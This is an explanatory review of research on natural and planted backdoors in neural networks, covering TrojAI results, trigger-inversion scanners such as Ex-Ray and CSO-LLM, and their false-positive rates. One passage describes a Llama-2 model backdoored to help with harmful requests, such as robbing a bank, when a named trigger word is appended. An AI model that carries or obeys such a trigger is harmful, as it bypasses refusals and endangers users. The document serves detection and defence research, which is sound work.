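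Existing scanners found far fewer triggers in the same downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65. But these scanners search only for patches, while the total of 315 covers all four classes of image backdoor. The gap therefore mostly reflects the size of the search space and isn't evidence that the older scanners are worse at finding patches. Widening the search to more kinds of transformation also raises the risk of false positives. A scanner that reported tampering whenever it found a working trigger within these limits would have flagged all 56 clean models.

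Some natural triggers are very small. One patch for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier from PyTorch's website, covers 0.9% of the picture, or about 22 × 22 pixels. It makes the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class. A planted trigger that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6%, five times the area. A scanner that used only trigger size would rank the clean VGG16 as more likely to be backdoored than the model with the planted trigger.

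In one sentiment classifier, which judges whether a film review is positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" changes the result from positive to negative for about 90% of test reviews in each of two collections, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. Reviews that mention "Rotten Tomatoes" might be negative more often, which could explain the trigger, but Tao and colleagues do not test this. Changing the result from negative to positive takes three words, "compelling refreshing refreshing". This trigger is less strange because the words are praise, and the classifier merely gives them too much weight. All 14 text classifiers had triggers of at most ten words that succeeded more than 80% of the time. Ten words is a small addition to a long IMDB review but a large one to the single sentences in the Rotten Tomatoes collection.

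The survey's image classifiers are no longer recent. The ImageNet models are from a 2021 release of PyTorch's library, and none of the 40 is a vision transformer. The 2024 version of the paper adds the one transformer described above, drops the two program-analysis models and still reports 315 backdoors. In the 2026 scans by Choudhary and colleagues, Neural Cleanse did flag most of the clean, slightly noisy vision transformers for traffic signs.

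Models that process computer code have natural backdoors too. *PELICAN*, by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, found them in normally trained models that analyse compiled programs, where a small fixed pattern such as one instruction can act as the trigger. *Securing Code Understanding*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), studied six language models for code, including StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, in 44 combinations of model, task and target. Natural backdoors were common in both the large and small models.

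### Where natural backdoors come from

Tao and colleagues consider the training data the main cause of natural backdoors. To test this, they built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers with different architectures, then applied them to five others. Most triggers still succeeded on more than 70% of images. The weakest, a style change meant to work on every class, succeeded on about half the images in three of the models, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

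The result shows that these triggers are not specific to one network, but it doesn't isolate the data as the cause, because all eight models were trained on the same images. The target class was also always "cat", and the single-pair triggers turned dogs into cats, two classes that classifiers often confuse even without a trigger.

The 2024 version adds an experiment in which Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a random 80% of the data. Triggers built on one model worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time, and all the triggers were mostly blue pixels. This makes it unlikely that a few unusual training images are responsible. But any two of these training sets share about 80% of their images, so a stronger test would use separate collections of pictures of the same ten classes.

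Architecture has a smaller effect. Triggers built on two networks from one family, such as ResNet or VGG, generally worked better within that family than outside it, though the patch that turned dogs into cats worked well across families. Training settings matter less still. Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 while changing one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Smaller batches (fewer images per training step) had the largest effect they describe. They lowered the success of existing triggers by about 20 percentage points, but the triggers still worked on roughly half the images or more. Chen and colleagues similarly found that in code models, bias in the data contributed to natural backdoors and the training procedure made little difference.

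*Training with More Confidence*, a 2022 paper by Wang, Ding and colleagues, offers another explanation, based on the network's geometry. An opaque patch sets the same pixels to the same values in every image. If an image had only three pixels (x, y, z) and the trigger set the third to z₀, every stamped image would lie on the plane z = z₀. A perfect trigger therefore exists when the classifier gives one label to that entire plane.

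They argue that such flat regions arise when parts of a network behave linearly. The usual activation function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so a neuron whose input is always positive behaves linearly. Their training method resets neurons that are almost always active and discards training images that activate these neurons in unusual ways.

The method works much better against planted backdoors than natural ones. Across the tests with poisoned data, the average success rate of planted triggers fell from 93.3% to 1.9%. In four models trained on clean data, the average success rate of natural triggers fell only from 71.5% to 40.8%, and accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 3.9 percentage points. If linearity were the main cause of both, the method should have removed natural triggers more thoroughly. Both explanations may be partly right. The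 data could supply a feature associated with one class, and a nearly linear network could let that feature outweigh the rest of the image.

### Removing natural backdoors by hardening

Methods designed to remove planted backdoors do little against natural ones. Fine-pruning, for example, deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, on the assumption that a planted backdoor uses neurons the ordinary task does not need. Tao and colleagues found that it left natural patch triggers as effective as before, as expected if these triggers depend on features the model uses for its ordinary task.

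Model hardening is more successful. It keeps training the model on images that carry freshly generated triggers, so that the model learns to classify them correctly anyway. Tao and colleagues hardened one CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways, using either patch triggers or triggers that change internal features, and then searched the hardened models for new triggers:

| | Original | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature changes |
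|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Success of fixed patches | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Success of patches that vary with the image | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Success of scattered pixels | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Success of replacing half the image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success of photo filters | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| Success of sunrise style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

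Hardening mainly protects against the class of trigger it uses. Hardening with patches lowers accuracy by 2.03 percentage points, although Tao and colleagues put the loss at less than 2%. The share of misclassified images rises from 6.9% to 9.0%, an increase of almost a third. The 2024 version contains only the more cautious claim that hardening might remove natural backdoors "to some extent", which is justified because only one model was tested.

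Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small changes designed to fool it, is a more demanding option. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained. Natural patch triggers exceeded the size limit only in the most robust model, whose accuracy on ordinary images was 56.1%, against 75.8% for the standard model. The success rate of style triggers showed no clear trend. It fell to 20% in one model but was back at 60% in another trained against stronger attacks.

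### Natural backdoors and universal adversarial perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern, added to the whole image, that fools an untampered classifier on many images. The search for it limits how much each pixel may change and usually counts any wrong label as a success.

Tao and colleagues treat natural backdoors as a broader category than universal perturbations. A natural backdoor has a specific target label, its trigger may be plainly visible, and it may alter an image's style or frequencies instead of adding a pattern to the pixels. Lukas and Kerschbaum instead stress the similarity between the two. They argue that finding a universal perturbation means optimising the same loss as Neural Cleanse, which is why Neural Cleanse can find a working trigger for any class.

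These positions are compatible because the main difference is the search space. A universal perturbation may change every pixel by a few brightness levels, while a patch trigger may change 1% of the pixels by any amount. Neither set of changes contains the other, so protection against one does not necessarily help against the other. In the 2024 version of the survey, Tao and colleagues tested this with a method that can prove a classifier's answer correct despite any universal perturbation below a certain strength. The method succeeded for 66% of handwritten digits and 41% of CIFAR-10 images, but for none of the images carrying a natural patch trigger.

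Chen and colleagues distinguish more sharply between universal perturbations, which are artificial patterns crafted to exploit a model's sensitivity, and natural triggers, which are features of the training data that the model has learned as shortcuts. The junco's beak and the word "tomatoes" fit this definition of a natural trigger, but the random-looking pixels that worked on the ResNet-50 don't. The distinction is also hard to apply in practice, because Chen and colleagues find their natural triggers by optimisation too. The search alone doesn't show whether a working pattern reflects something in the training data.

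### Whether a natural backdoor is a false positive

Researchers disagree about whether reporting a natural backdoor in a clean model is really an error.

Liu and colleagues consider it a false alarm when a scanner flags a model for a natural backdoor. They write that models and their makers "should not be blamed for these inevitable natural backdoors", since any model that separates two similar birds may have one. They compare backdoor scanners with virus scanners, which are of little use if they constantly raise false alarms. In their view, nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, but a model with a natural one is usable with some care. They suggest that makers publish measures of how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where to expect natural triggers.

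Tao and colleagues call natural backdoors "as dangerous as" planted ones because attackers can exploit both equally. They compare natural backdoors to ordinary software vulnerabilities, which are mostly accidental but still need fixing. On this view, a scanner that finds the VGG16 patch has worked correctly.

Liu and all five co-authors are also among the ten people who wrote the 2022 survey, which suggests that the positions do not really conflict. Liu and colleagues are asking whether somebody tampered with the model, while the survey is about whether somebody could exploit it. Nobody has tampered with a clean model, but an attacker could still exploit it if it has a small, reliable trigger.

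Both sides overstate their case somewhat. Not all natural backdoors are inevitable. Two octagons that differ only in a symbol will always be easy to confuse. But Liu and colleagues themselves say that a natural trigger between dissimilar classes may point to a bias in the data, which a better dataset could reduce. Hardening can also weaken many patch triggers, with moderate drawbacks. A maker who skips these steps has not tampered with the model but might still deserve some criticism.

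Natural backdoors can be less dangerous than planted ones. An attacker who planted a trigger knows it in advance and can use it without seeing the finished model. To exploit a natural backdoor, an attacker must first find it, which requires access to the model or to a similar one. This requirement is an obstacle when a company keeps its model private, but not when anyone can download it. Natural triggers also tend to be less reliable, as Chen and colleagues found for code models. An attacker with full access to a model can already compute a separate adversarial example for each image, so a natural backdoor mainly adds the convenience of a single pattern, perhaps printable as a sticker, that works on many images without further computation.

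Whether a scan's result counts as an error depends on whether the scan is meant to detect tampering or vulnerability. If a scanner flagged all 56 models in the survey, it would have made 56 errors about tampering and none about vulnerability. For a buyer who suspects a supplier, an alarm is evidence of tampering only if backdoored models set it off more often than clean ones. A search wide enough to find a trigger in every clean model can't provide that evidence, however well the triggers work.

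## Clean models in the TrojAI competition, from image classifiers to language models

In TrojAI, a US research programme, teams competed to detect backdoors in models using scanners. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, began the programme in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The organisers trained the models themselves and counted any alarm on a clean model as an error.

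In each round, the teams developed their detectors on labelled example models and submitted the software to NIST. NIST ran it on hidden test models, using machines without an internet connection. For each model, the detector returned a probability that the model had a planted backdoor. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered text, object detection, malware detection, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 models in all, about half of them backdoored.

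The teams used two main methods, trigger inversion and statistical analysis of a model's weights. A detector that relied on weight analysis could therefore misjudge a clean model without searching for a trigger.

### Clean models that many detectors misjudged

Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that were hard to recognise as clean. For each round they took every team's best submission and counted a model as misjudged by a team if the detector's answer fell on the wrong side of 0.5. A clean model that at least half of the teams misjudged became a "natural vulnerability candidate". The counts for the first twelve rounds were:

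| Round | Task | Clean test models | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | Image classification | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | Image classification | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | Image classification | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 5 | Text: sentiment | 252 | 36 | 14% |
| 6 | Text: sentiment | 240 | 16 | 7% |
| 7 | Text: recognising names | 192 | 8 | 4% |
| 8 | Text: answering questions | 180 | 7 | 4% |
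| 9 | Text | 216 | 22 | 10% |
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| 11 | Image classification | 108 | 1 | 1% |
| 12 | Malware in PDF files | 60 | 2 | 3% |

That makes 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share is higher for text (8%) than for image classification (5%), but most of this difference comes from round 5.

A candidate model may not have a natural backdoor, because chance alone could produce similar numbers. If four teams each misjudged 10% of the clean models, and their errors were independent, at least two teams would misjudge the same model about 5% of the time. If only two teams had a good enough submission, one error would make a model a candidate, and 19% of the clean models would be candidates.

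To see whether the candidates had anything in common, Reese and colleagues compared how they and the other clean models had been trained. For each training setting, they drew 10,000 random groups of models, each as large as the group of candidates. They compared the candidates' values with those of each random group using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of one group but only 20% of the other had a value of 4 or less, the distance would be at least 0.7. They then averaged these distances and did the same for each random group against the others. They counted a setting as significant if the candidates' average was higher than that of 95% of the random groups.

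In round 4, the only significant setting was the strength of adversarial training, and the candidates most often had the highest strength available. In round 5, the strength and method of adversarial training were both significant, and so was the training dataset. Half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, whereas an even spread across the round's 11 datasets would have put about three in each. A single dataset was also overrepresented among the candidates in rounds 6 and 9.

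Reese and colleagues warn that these patterns did not appear in every round, that many models with the same settings caused no trouble, and that their analysis does not establish a cause. A dataset might give models natural backdoors, or it might just differ enough from the others that detectors tuned on other models perform poorly on models trained on it. They also tested each setting separately, so an irrelevant one could appear to matter by chance. The result for adversarial training is more convincing than the rest because it was in the same direction in two rounds with very different tasks.

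It is also surprising because Liu and colleagues write that IARPA introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. They found that it helped somewhat, since their scanner ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3 than in round 2 for a given limit on patch size. But when ABS also searched for photo filters, it flagged 334 of 504 clean models in round 3 (66%), up from 293 of 552 in round 2 (53%). Adversarial training may make small natural patches rarer while leaving other natural triggers in place. It may also change models in ways that make detectors less accurate for reasons unrelated to triggers. The comparison of training settings does not distinguish between these explanations.

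### Two very different figures for round 2

The final report lists only 2 of the 72 clean test models in round 2 as candidates for natural backdoors. Yet Liu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean training models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

The two figures measure different things. The 40% is close to the 39% false alarm rate of a single scanner, ABS, when it reported any working patch of up to 900 pixels. The 2 out of 72 are models that half of the teams' best detectors misclassified, and a good detector can find a natural trigger in a model and still classify the model as clean.

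The models also came from different sets, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. If every team had used a detector with a 39% false alarm rate, between 28 and 37 of the 72 test models would have become candidates, depending on whether four teams made the same mistakes or independent ones. The best submissions must therefore have been much better at recognizing clean models than ABS was on its own. ABS's result on the hidden test set supports this, since its cross-entropy loss was 0.685 and a detector that outputs 0.5 for every model scores 0.693.

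The 39% depends on the patch size limit, as the experiments with larger patches showed, and the 3% depends on how well the teams had learned to ignore natural triggers, so neither figure is a count of natural backdoors.

### Patch attacks on traffic sign models

Reese and colleagues searched the models of round 11 for triggers like the planted ones, which is a direct way to find out whether clean models contain them. These models classify synthetic traffic signs on photographic backgrounds, and the planted triggers were photo filters and polygons on the sign. For every test model, clean or backdoored, the researchers optimised patches to cause the same misclassification in as many images as possible.

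They tried six kinds of patch. Three were in the top right corner of the image and were 48, 32 or 16 pixels wide, in images 256 pixels wide. The other three covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of the sign itself. The smallest patches on the sign resembled the planted polygons. They ran each attack five times, from different random starting points and with a randomly chosen source class.

Large patches worked on nearly all models, probably because a large enough patch acts as the main sign in the picture. Small patches worked better on the sign than in the corner, where they typically succeeded on less than 20% of images, though a few did much better. Clean and backdoored models gave similar results for all six kinds of patch, except that small and medium patches on the sign sometimes had very high success rates in backdoored models only.

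The exception came from the planted triggers. Reese and colleagues examined the small patches on the sign that worked more than 80% of the time in backdoored models. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent it to the same target class as that trigger, and most of them looked like the trigger. One patch reproduced the effect of a photo filter. Once they removed all patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and backdoored models disappeared. No remaining small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time.

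They also checked whether any patch would work. Black squares and random noise in the corner had no effect at any size. Small patches of noise or of an unfamiliar sign, placed on the sign itself, almost always had success rates below 10%, though a small black patch occasionally did better. Optimised patches always worked best, so covering part of the sign does not explain their success.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are a different class of attack from planted ones and do not appear to have distorted the competition's scores. This is reasonable for round 11, but that round was a poor place to look for a problem. Only 1 of its 108 clean models was a candidate, the lowest share of any round, and the models had been adversarially trained. The probes were meant to test whether the clean models with effective patches are the ones that detectors flag, but the report does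 not give this correlation. In round 2, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found a clean model with a natural trigger about as small as a planted one.

The gap in reliability also reflects a choice by the organisers, who generally admitted a backdoored model only if its trigger worked nearly every time. Reese and colleagues later tested detectors on models with less reliable planted triggers. On models that answer questions about a text, the median detector lost less than 0.05 in AUC. (The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On language models, four detectors that had reached a perfect AUC of 1.0 did worse, and the worst fell to roughly 0.5. The language-model test included only 12 models with weaker triggers, but it suggests that a detector cannot always rely on planted triggers being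 more reliable than natural ones.

The report's closing chapter claims more than the data support. It states that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives and that TrojAI overcame the problem with statistical techniques and patch attacks. But the statistical study didn't establish that the misjudged models had natural backdoors, and the patch attacks didn't remove any false positives. The chapter also lists finding reliable ways to tell natural triggers from planted ones as a task for future research.

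### Weaknesses tied to the conditions of a photograph

Some natural weaknesses have nothing to do with patches. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so that a military base could pass as a school by building one. They propose a score for such weaknesses. Suppose a model misclassifies a share p of the images of one class under one condition, such as a certain time of day, and a share p′ under all other conditions. With n and n′ images in the two groups and an overall error rate p*, the score is

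S = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

If the model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 morning images and 300 of 1,000 other images, the score is −11.2. The whole model's score is the largest absolute score for any class and condition.

One test used a vision transformer that sorts satellite images into about 60 types of facility with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock scored −14.3 against all others, and images from one band of longitudes scored −15.5. These scores are inflated because they were the largest found in a search over many time windows and map zones. Even after correcting for up to about 1,900 splits per class, however, a score of roughly 5 in magnitude would be significant.

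The differences in accuracy are therefore real, but time of day may not cause them. The score assumes that attributes such as time and place are independent, but satellite images from one region may well have been taken at the same time of day. The score also doesn't require the errors to go to one class, so a model could score highly without having any trigger that Neural Cleanse would look for. Reese and colleagues suggest checking whether high-scoring clean models produce more false positives, but they haven't done so yet.

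### Models that combine images and text

*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study partly funded by TrojAI, shows more directly what a wider search does to clean models. It scanned models that answer questions about pictures. Some had a backdoor that required both a patch in the picture and a trigger word in the question. Searching for either trigger alone failed, so *TIJO* searched for both together.

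Searching for the patch in pixels didn't work. The models first pass a picture through an object detector, which might ignore the patch. Sur and colleagues therefore let the optimiser change the detector's output, adding the same pattern to the features of all 36 regions it finds in a picture. They ran the search for every possible answer and kept the result with the lowest loss. A simple classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then predicted whether the model had a backdoor.

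This search also reached a loss near zero on some clean models. Sur and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of natural backdoors. Certain architectures were more prone to it, including two versions of a design called BAN.

They also ran the joint search on models whose trigger was only a word or only a patch. The table compares it with a search of the right kind alone. It gives the AUC for two ways of judging a model, by how often the recovered trigger changes the answer and by the lowest loss:

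| Planted trigger | What the search may change | AUC from success rate | AUC from loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Text | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Word | Text and image features | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Single-colour patch | Image features | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Single-colour patch | Text and image features | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch | Image features | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch | Text and image features | 0.54 | 0.95 |

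With the wider search, the success rate became almost useless for telling backdoored models from clean ones. Sur and colleagues explain that some combined triggers change the answer even in clean models. The loss still separated the two groups well, because it also measures the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Whether these triggers became false positives therefore depended on which measure the scanner used.

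The feature-space triggers found in clean models may not be usable. An attacker can submit a picture but can't set the object detector's output, and there may be no picture that produces the required features. Sur and colleagues turned feature patterns into image patches only for backdoored models. The natural backdoors in clean models could be like triggers that need pixel values of 2000, which work in the search space but not in any real input.

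### When the search space is a vocabulary

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Trigger inversion means searching for a short sequence of tokens that forces a certain response. The search space grows quickly with the length of the sequence. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion sequences of three, and one of 150,000 allows more than 3 quadrillion. An optimiser also can't change one token gradually into another, as it can with the brightness of a pixel.

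The TrojAI report has a chapter called "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but all the triggers it examines were planted. The chapter measures attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes the next one. Reese and colleagues used a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters that obeyed harmful requests when they ended in "CalatheaOrnata". The model refused a request for help with robbing a bank but agreed when the trigger was added, and it gave the trigger high attention. They also compared three Gemma-2 models with 9 billion parameters: a clean one, one with the trigger "thick" and one with the trigger "seriously". Over five prompts for each word, the model with that trigger gave the word more attention than the other two models did.

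The Gemma-2 comparison does include a clean model, but it relies on knowing the trigger beforehand. One clean model and ten prompts are also too few to estimate how often a scan would raise a false alarm. The chapter describes its work as a first step towards studying natural triggers, but it contains no data on them.

Li, Yang and colleagues at Penn State University (2025; unrelated to the Li of the watermark experiment) point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that many words naturally push even a clean language model towards a response, a problem that hardly exists for pixels. If somebody adds "magnificent" to a negative film review, a model that now calls the review positive is not really making a mistake. An attacker would also avoid such a word because it is easy to spot. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger search has to exclude these words, or it will mistake them for a backdoor.

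One way to exclude natural triggers is an explicit blacklist. Before training Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to classify reviews, the researchers prompted it to measure how strongly it associated each token with each answer. Excluding all tokens with a probability above 80% for "positive" removed 3,088 tokens. Lowering the threshold to 65% removed 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary. A stricter blacklist therefore leaves fewer natural triggers in, but it can also remove the planted trigger. The researchers' blacklist missed positive words in other languages, such as the Romanian "sănătos" (healthy). A blacklist made before training would probably also miss associations that the model learns from its training reviews, such as the one the earlier sentiment classifier may have learned for "tomatoes".

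So they added a penalty that discourages the search from using words that resemble the target class. They tested the combination on five clean and five backdoored models, each with "positive" and "negative" as possible targets. A threshold separated the five real backdoors from the other 15 cases. But they chose it after seeing the results, and five clean models are too few to show that false positives are rare.

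### Natural words that beat the planted trigger

The group's next paper measures how strong the natural words are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, score a candidate trigger z for a target class t by

M(z) = average of [ p(correct class) − p(t) ]

over texts from the other classes, with z added to each. The score is near 1 if the trigger does nothing and near −1 if it makes the model confident in the target class every time.

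They trained one clean and one backdoored version of Flan-T5-small on film reviews. The planted trigger, "Tell me seriously", scored −0.988 in the backdoored model. In the clean model, "infectious thoroughly incontournable" (the last word is French for "unmissable") scored −0.997 for the positive class, which means that adding these three words to negative reviews led the model to assign the positive class an average probability of about 99.8%. The natural trigger was therefore slightly stronger than the planted one, whereas in the round 11 patch attacks planted triggers were clearly more reliable than natural ones.

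Strong natural triggers also make the planted one harder to find. Li and colleagues extend candidate sequences step by step, keeping the 20 best at each length. In the backdoored model, "seriously" ranked only 830th among single tokens, behind words such as "Effective" and "infectious", so the search would have dropped it at the first step. A blacklist based on the finished model would not have helped, because that model classified "seriously" alone as positive with a probability of at least 98%.

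Their remedy is a better version of the penalty. For a given layer inside the model, they calculate the change that the trigger causes and compare it with the direction that leads from texts of other classes to texts of the target class. C(z) is the average cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The search then minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

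With λ = 50, "Effective" has M = 0.241 and C = 0.327, so its J is 16.6 and it falls from first place to 2,354th. "Seriously" has a higher M, 0.798, but its C is 0.100, so its J is 5.8 and it rises from 830th place to second.

Li and colleagues then tested four language models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on two tasks: judging sentiment and sorting questions into seven topics. For each combination they trained ten clean models and several sets of ten backdoored ones. They counted a backdoor as detected only if the scanner also named the right target class. The totals over all eight combinations, using the backdoored models with the higher amount of poisoned data, are:

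| Method | Clean models flagged (of 80) | Backdoors detected (of 320) |
|---|---|---|
| Token search with penalty | 5 | 305 |
| Search over continuous vectors with penalty | 10 | 281 |
| Token search without penalty | 76 | 8 |
| DBS | 54 | 118 |
| PICCOLO | 8 | 155 |
| CLIBE | 56 | 53 |

The first and third rows are the most informative because the two methods differ only in the penalty. Adding it cut the share of clean models flagged from 95% to 6%. The scanner also went from almost never identifying the right target in a backdoored model to finding nearly every backdoor. Keeping natural words out of the search reduced both false alarms and missed backdoors, whereas tighter limits on image triggers usually reduced one but increased the other.

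The way the scanner reaches a verdict makes the difference easier to understand. With only two classes, it can't look for an outlier, so it reports a backdoor if the best triggers for either class have an average score below −0.9. Natural words in a clean model pass that mark easily. With seven topics, it compares the strongest class with the other six. If G is the cumulative distribution fitted to the scores of those six and μ the strength of the strongest class, the p-value is

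1 − G(μ)⁶

which allows for the choice of the most extreme of several classes. A model counts as backdoored if this is below 5%. The search with the penalty flagged 2 of the 40 clean topic models, exactly the intended rate. The search without it flagged all 40, so correcting for the number of classes is no help when one topic simply has stronger words than the others.

The results for DBS, PICCOLO and CLIBE deserve less trust because Li and colleagues adapted these older methods to new models and changed some of their settings. CLIBE flagged all ten clean models in four of the eight combinations and none in another, which seems more likely to come from a badly placed threshold than from a difference in natural backdoors. The tests also cover only models that choose from a fixed list of one-token answers, so they don't show how often a scan would flag a clean chatbot that can answer freely.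 The token search is also slow, taking about 23 hours per model on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 20 minutes for the search over continuous vectors.

Excluding natural words also causes the method to miss some backdoors. Li and colleagues planted backdoors in sentiment classifiers, using positive words as triggers. The token search still found all ten backdoors when the trigger was "magnificent", but both versions of their method missed all ten when it was "fabulous magnificent", although that trigger worked every time.

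They reply that such an attack is easy to notice in other ways. The models had also become too sensitive to other positive words. Twenty such words, tried one at a time, changed the answer for a median of 42% of texts, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". ONION, a tool that removes out-of-place words from incoming text, found both trigger words but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4%. It also detected the rare token "mb", another trigger in their tests, but not "Tell me seriously".

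## Tests of methods that separate natural from planted triggers

*CSO-LLM* uses a penalty to keep natural words out of its search over language. Among methods for image classifiers, some run a wide search and then check each trigger it finds, whereas TABOR uses penalties to narrow the search beforehand. Others compare the suspect model with a repaired copy or with models known to be clean. All of these methods must tell natural triggers from planted ones by something other than size, because a natural trigger can be as small as a planted one.

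### How Ex-Ray compares a trigger with its target class

Liu and colleagues' filter, Ex-Ray, examines the features that make up a trigger. A natural trigger works by supplying features of the target class, so it should change the same neurons that distinguish the victim class from the target class. A planted trigger, such as a purple polygon on a traffic sign, can consist of features unrelated to either class.

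Ex-Ray starts from a trigger that another scanner has found, which turns images of a victim class V into a target class T. It splits the network at an inner layer, usually the second-last convolutional one. The first part, g, computes the layer's outputs, and the second part, h, turns them into a label. Ex-Ray then looks for a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, such that exchanging the masked neurons exchanges the predictions:

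h((1 − M)·g(x_V) + M·g(x_T)) = T

h((1 − M)·g(x_T) + M·g(x_V)) = V

A mask of all ones always satisfies both conditions, since it exchanges everything. The optimiser starts from this mask and reduces the sum of its entries as far as the conditions allow. It pairs images from the two classes at random instead of trying every pair, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of images.

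Ex-Ray computes two such masks. M₁ separates victim images from target images, and M₂ separates victim images from the same images with the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(sum of M₁, sum of M₂)

with β = 0.8. Suppose a layer has five neurons and M₁ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.5). If M₂ is (0.9, 1, 0, 0.2, 0), the overlap is 1.7 and the smaller mask sums to 2.1. The ratio is 0.81, so the trigger is natural. If M₂ is (0, 0.2, 1, 0.9, 0), the ratio is only 0.10 and the trigger counts as planted.

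The optimiser can find different masks for the same features, so Ex-Ray also tests whether each mask works on the pair of image sets used to find the other. If M₁ swaps the predictions between victim images with and without the trigger, and M₂ swaps them between victim and target images, the trigger again counts as natural. Ex-Ray classifies a model as clean if all the triggers found in it are natural.

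Computing masks in both directions matters because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target class. In one clean TrojAI model, the recovered trigger resembled the symbol on the target sign. Yet the masks computed in only one direction shared a single entry, while those computed in both directions shared many.

### What Ex-Ray removes and what it costs

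Liu and colleagues applied Ex-Ray to the triggers that ABS found in TrojAI models and in a small set of ImageNet classifiers. They gave ABS generous size limits so that it would miss few backdoors and raise many false alarms.

| Models and trigger type | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray | Backdoored models flagged, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
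| Round 2, photo filters | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
| Round 3, polygons | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| Round 3, photo filters | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
| Round 4, polygons | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| Round 4, photo filters | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 17 | 0 | 7 of 7 | 7 |

The paper's main claim is that Ex-Ray removes 78 to 100% of false positives and adds 0 to 30% to the missed backdoors. The best figures in both ranges come from the 24 ImageNet models. On the TrojAI models, Ex-Ray removed 78 to 91% of false positives but discarded 15 to 30% of correct detections.

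That trade-off is still worthwhile for most users. For polygon triggers in round 2, ABS alone was 2.3 times as likely to flag a backdoored model as a clean one, while ABS with Ex-Ray was 21 times as likely. If 1% of the models in circulation were backdoored, about 17% of the models flagged by ABS with Ex-Ray would be backdoored, compared with 2% for ABS alone.

The results on the hidden test models are the most trustworthy evidence because Liu and colleagues did not know which of those models were clean. After tuning on the training models, they raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

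Ex-Ray also helped other scanners, though less consistently. On round 2, it cut Neural Cleanse's false alarms from 332 to 73 of 552 clean models, but correct detections also fell from 180 to 127 of 252 trojaned models. It removed only 64% of the false alarms from a trigger generator built by SRI, another TrojAI team. SRI's complete system, which has its own trained classifier, flagged only 17 of 158 clean models without Ex-Ray. Adding Ex-Ray reduced this to 9 and lost one correct detection.

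Ex-Ray reduces the false alarms that come with a wider search but doesn't eliminate them. In round 2, raising the size limit from 900 to 1,600 pixels with Ex-Ray found 12 more backdoored models and added 27 false alarms. For photo filters, Liu and colleagues varied how similar the filtered picture had to remain to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. Lowering the requirement from 0.9 to 0.7 raised detections from 145 to 204 and false alarms from 4 to 32. Round 3 followed the same pattern. In round 4, oddly, the loosest setting for photo filters lowered both detections and false alarms.

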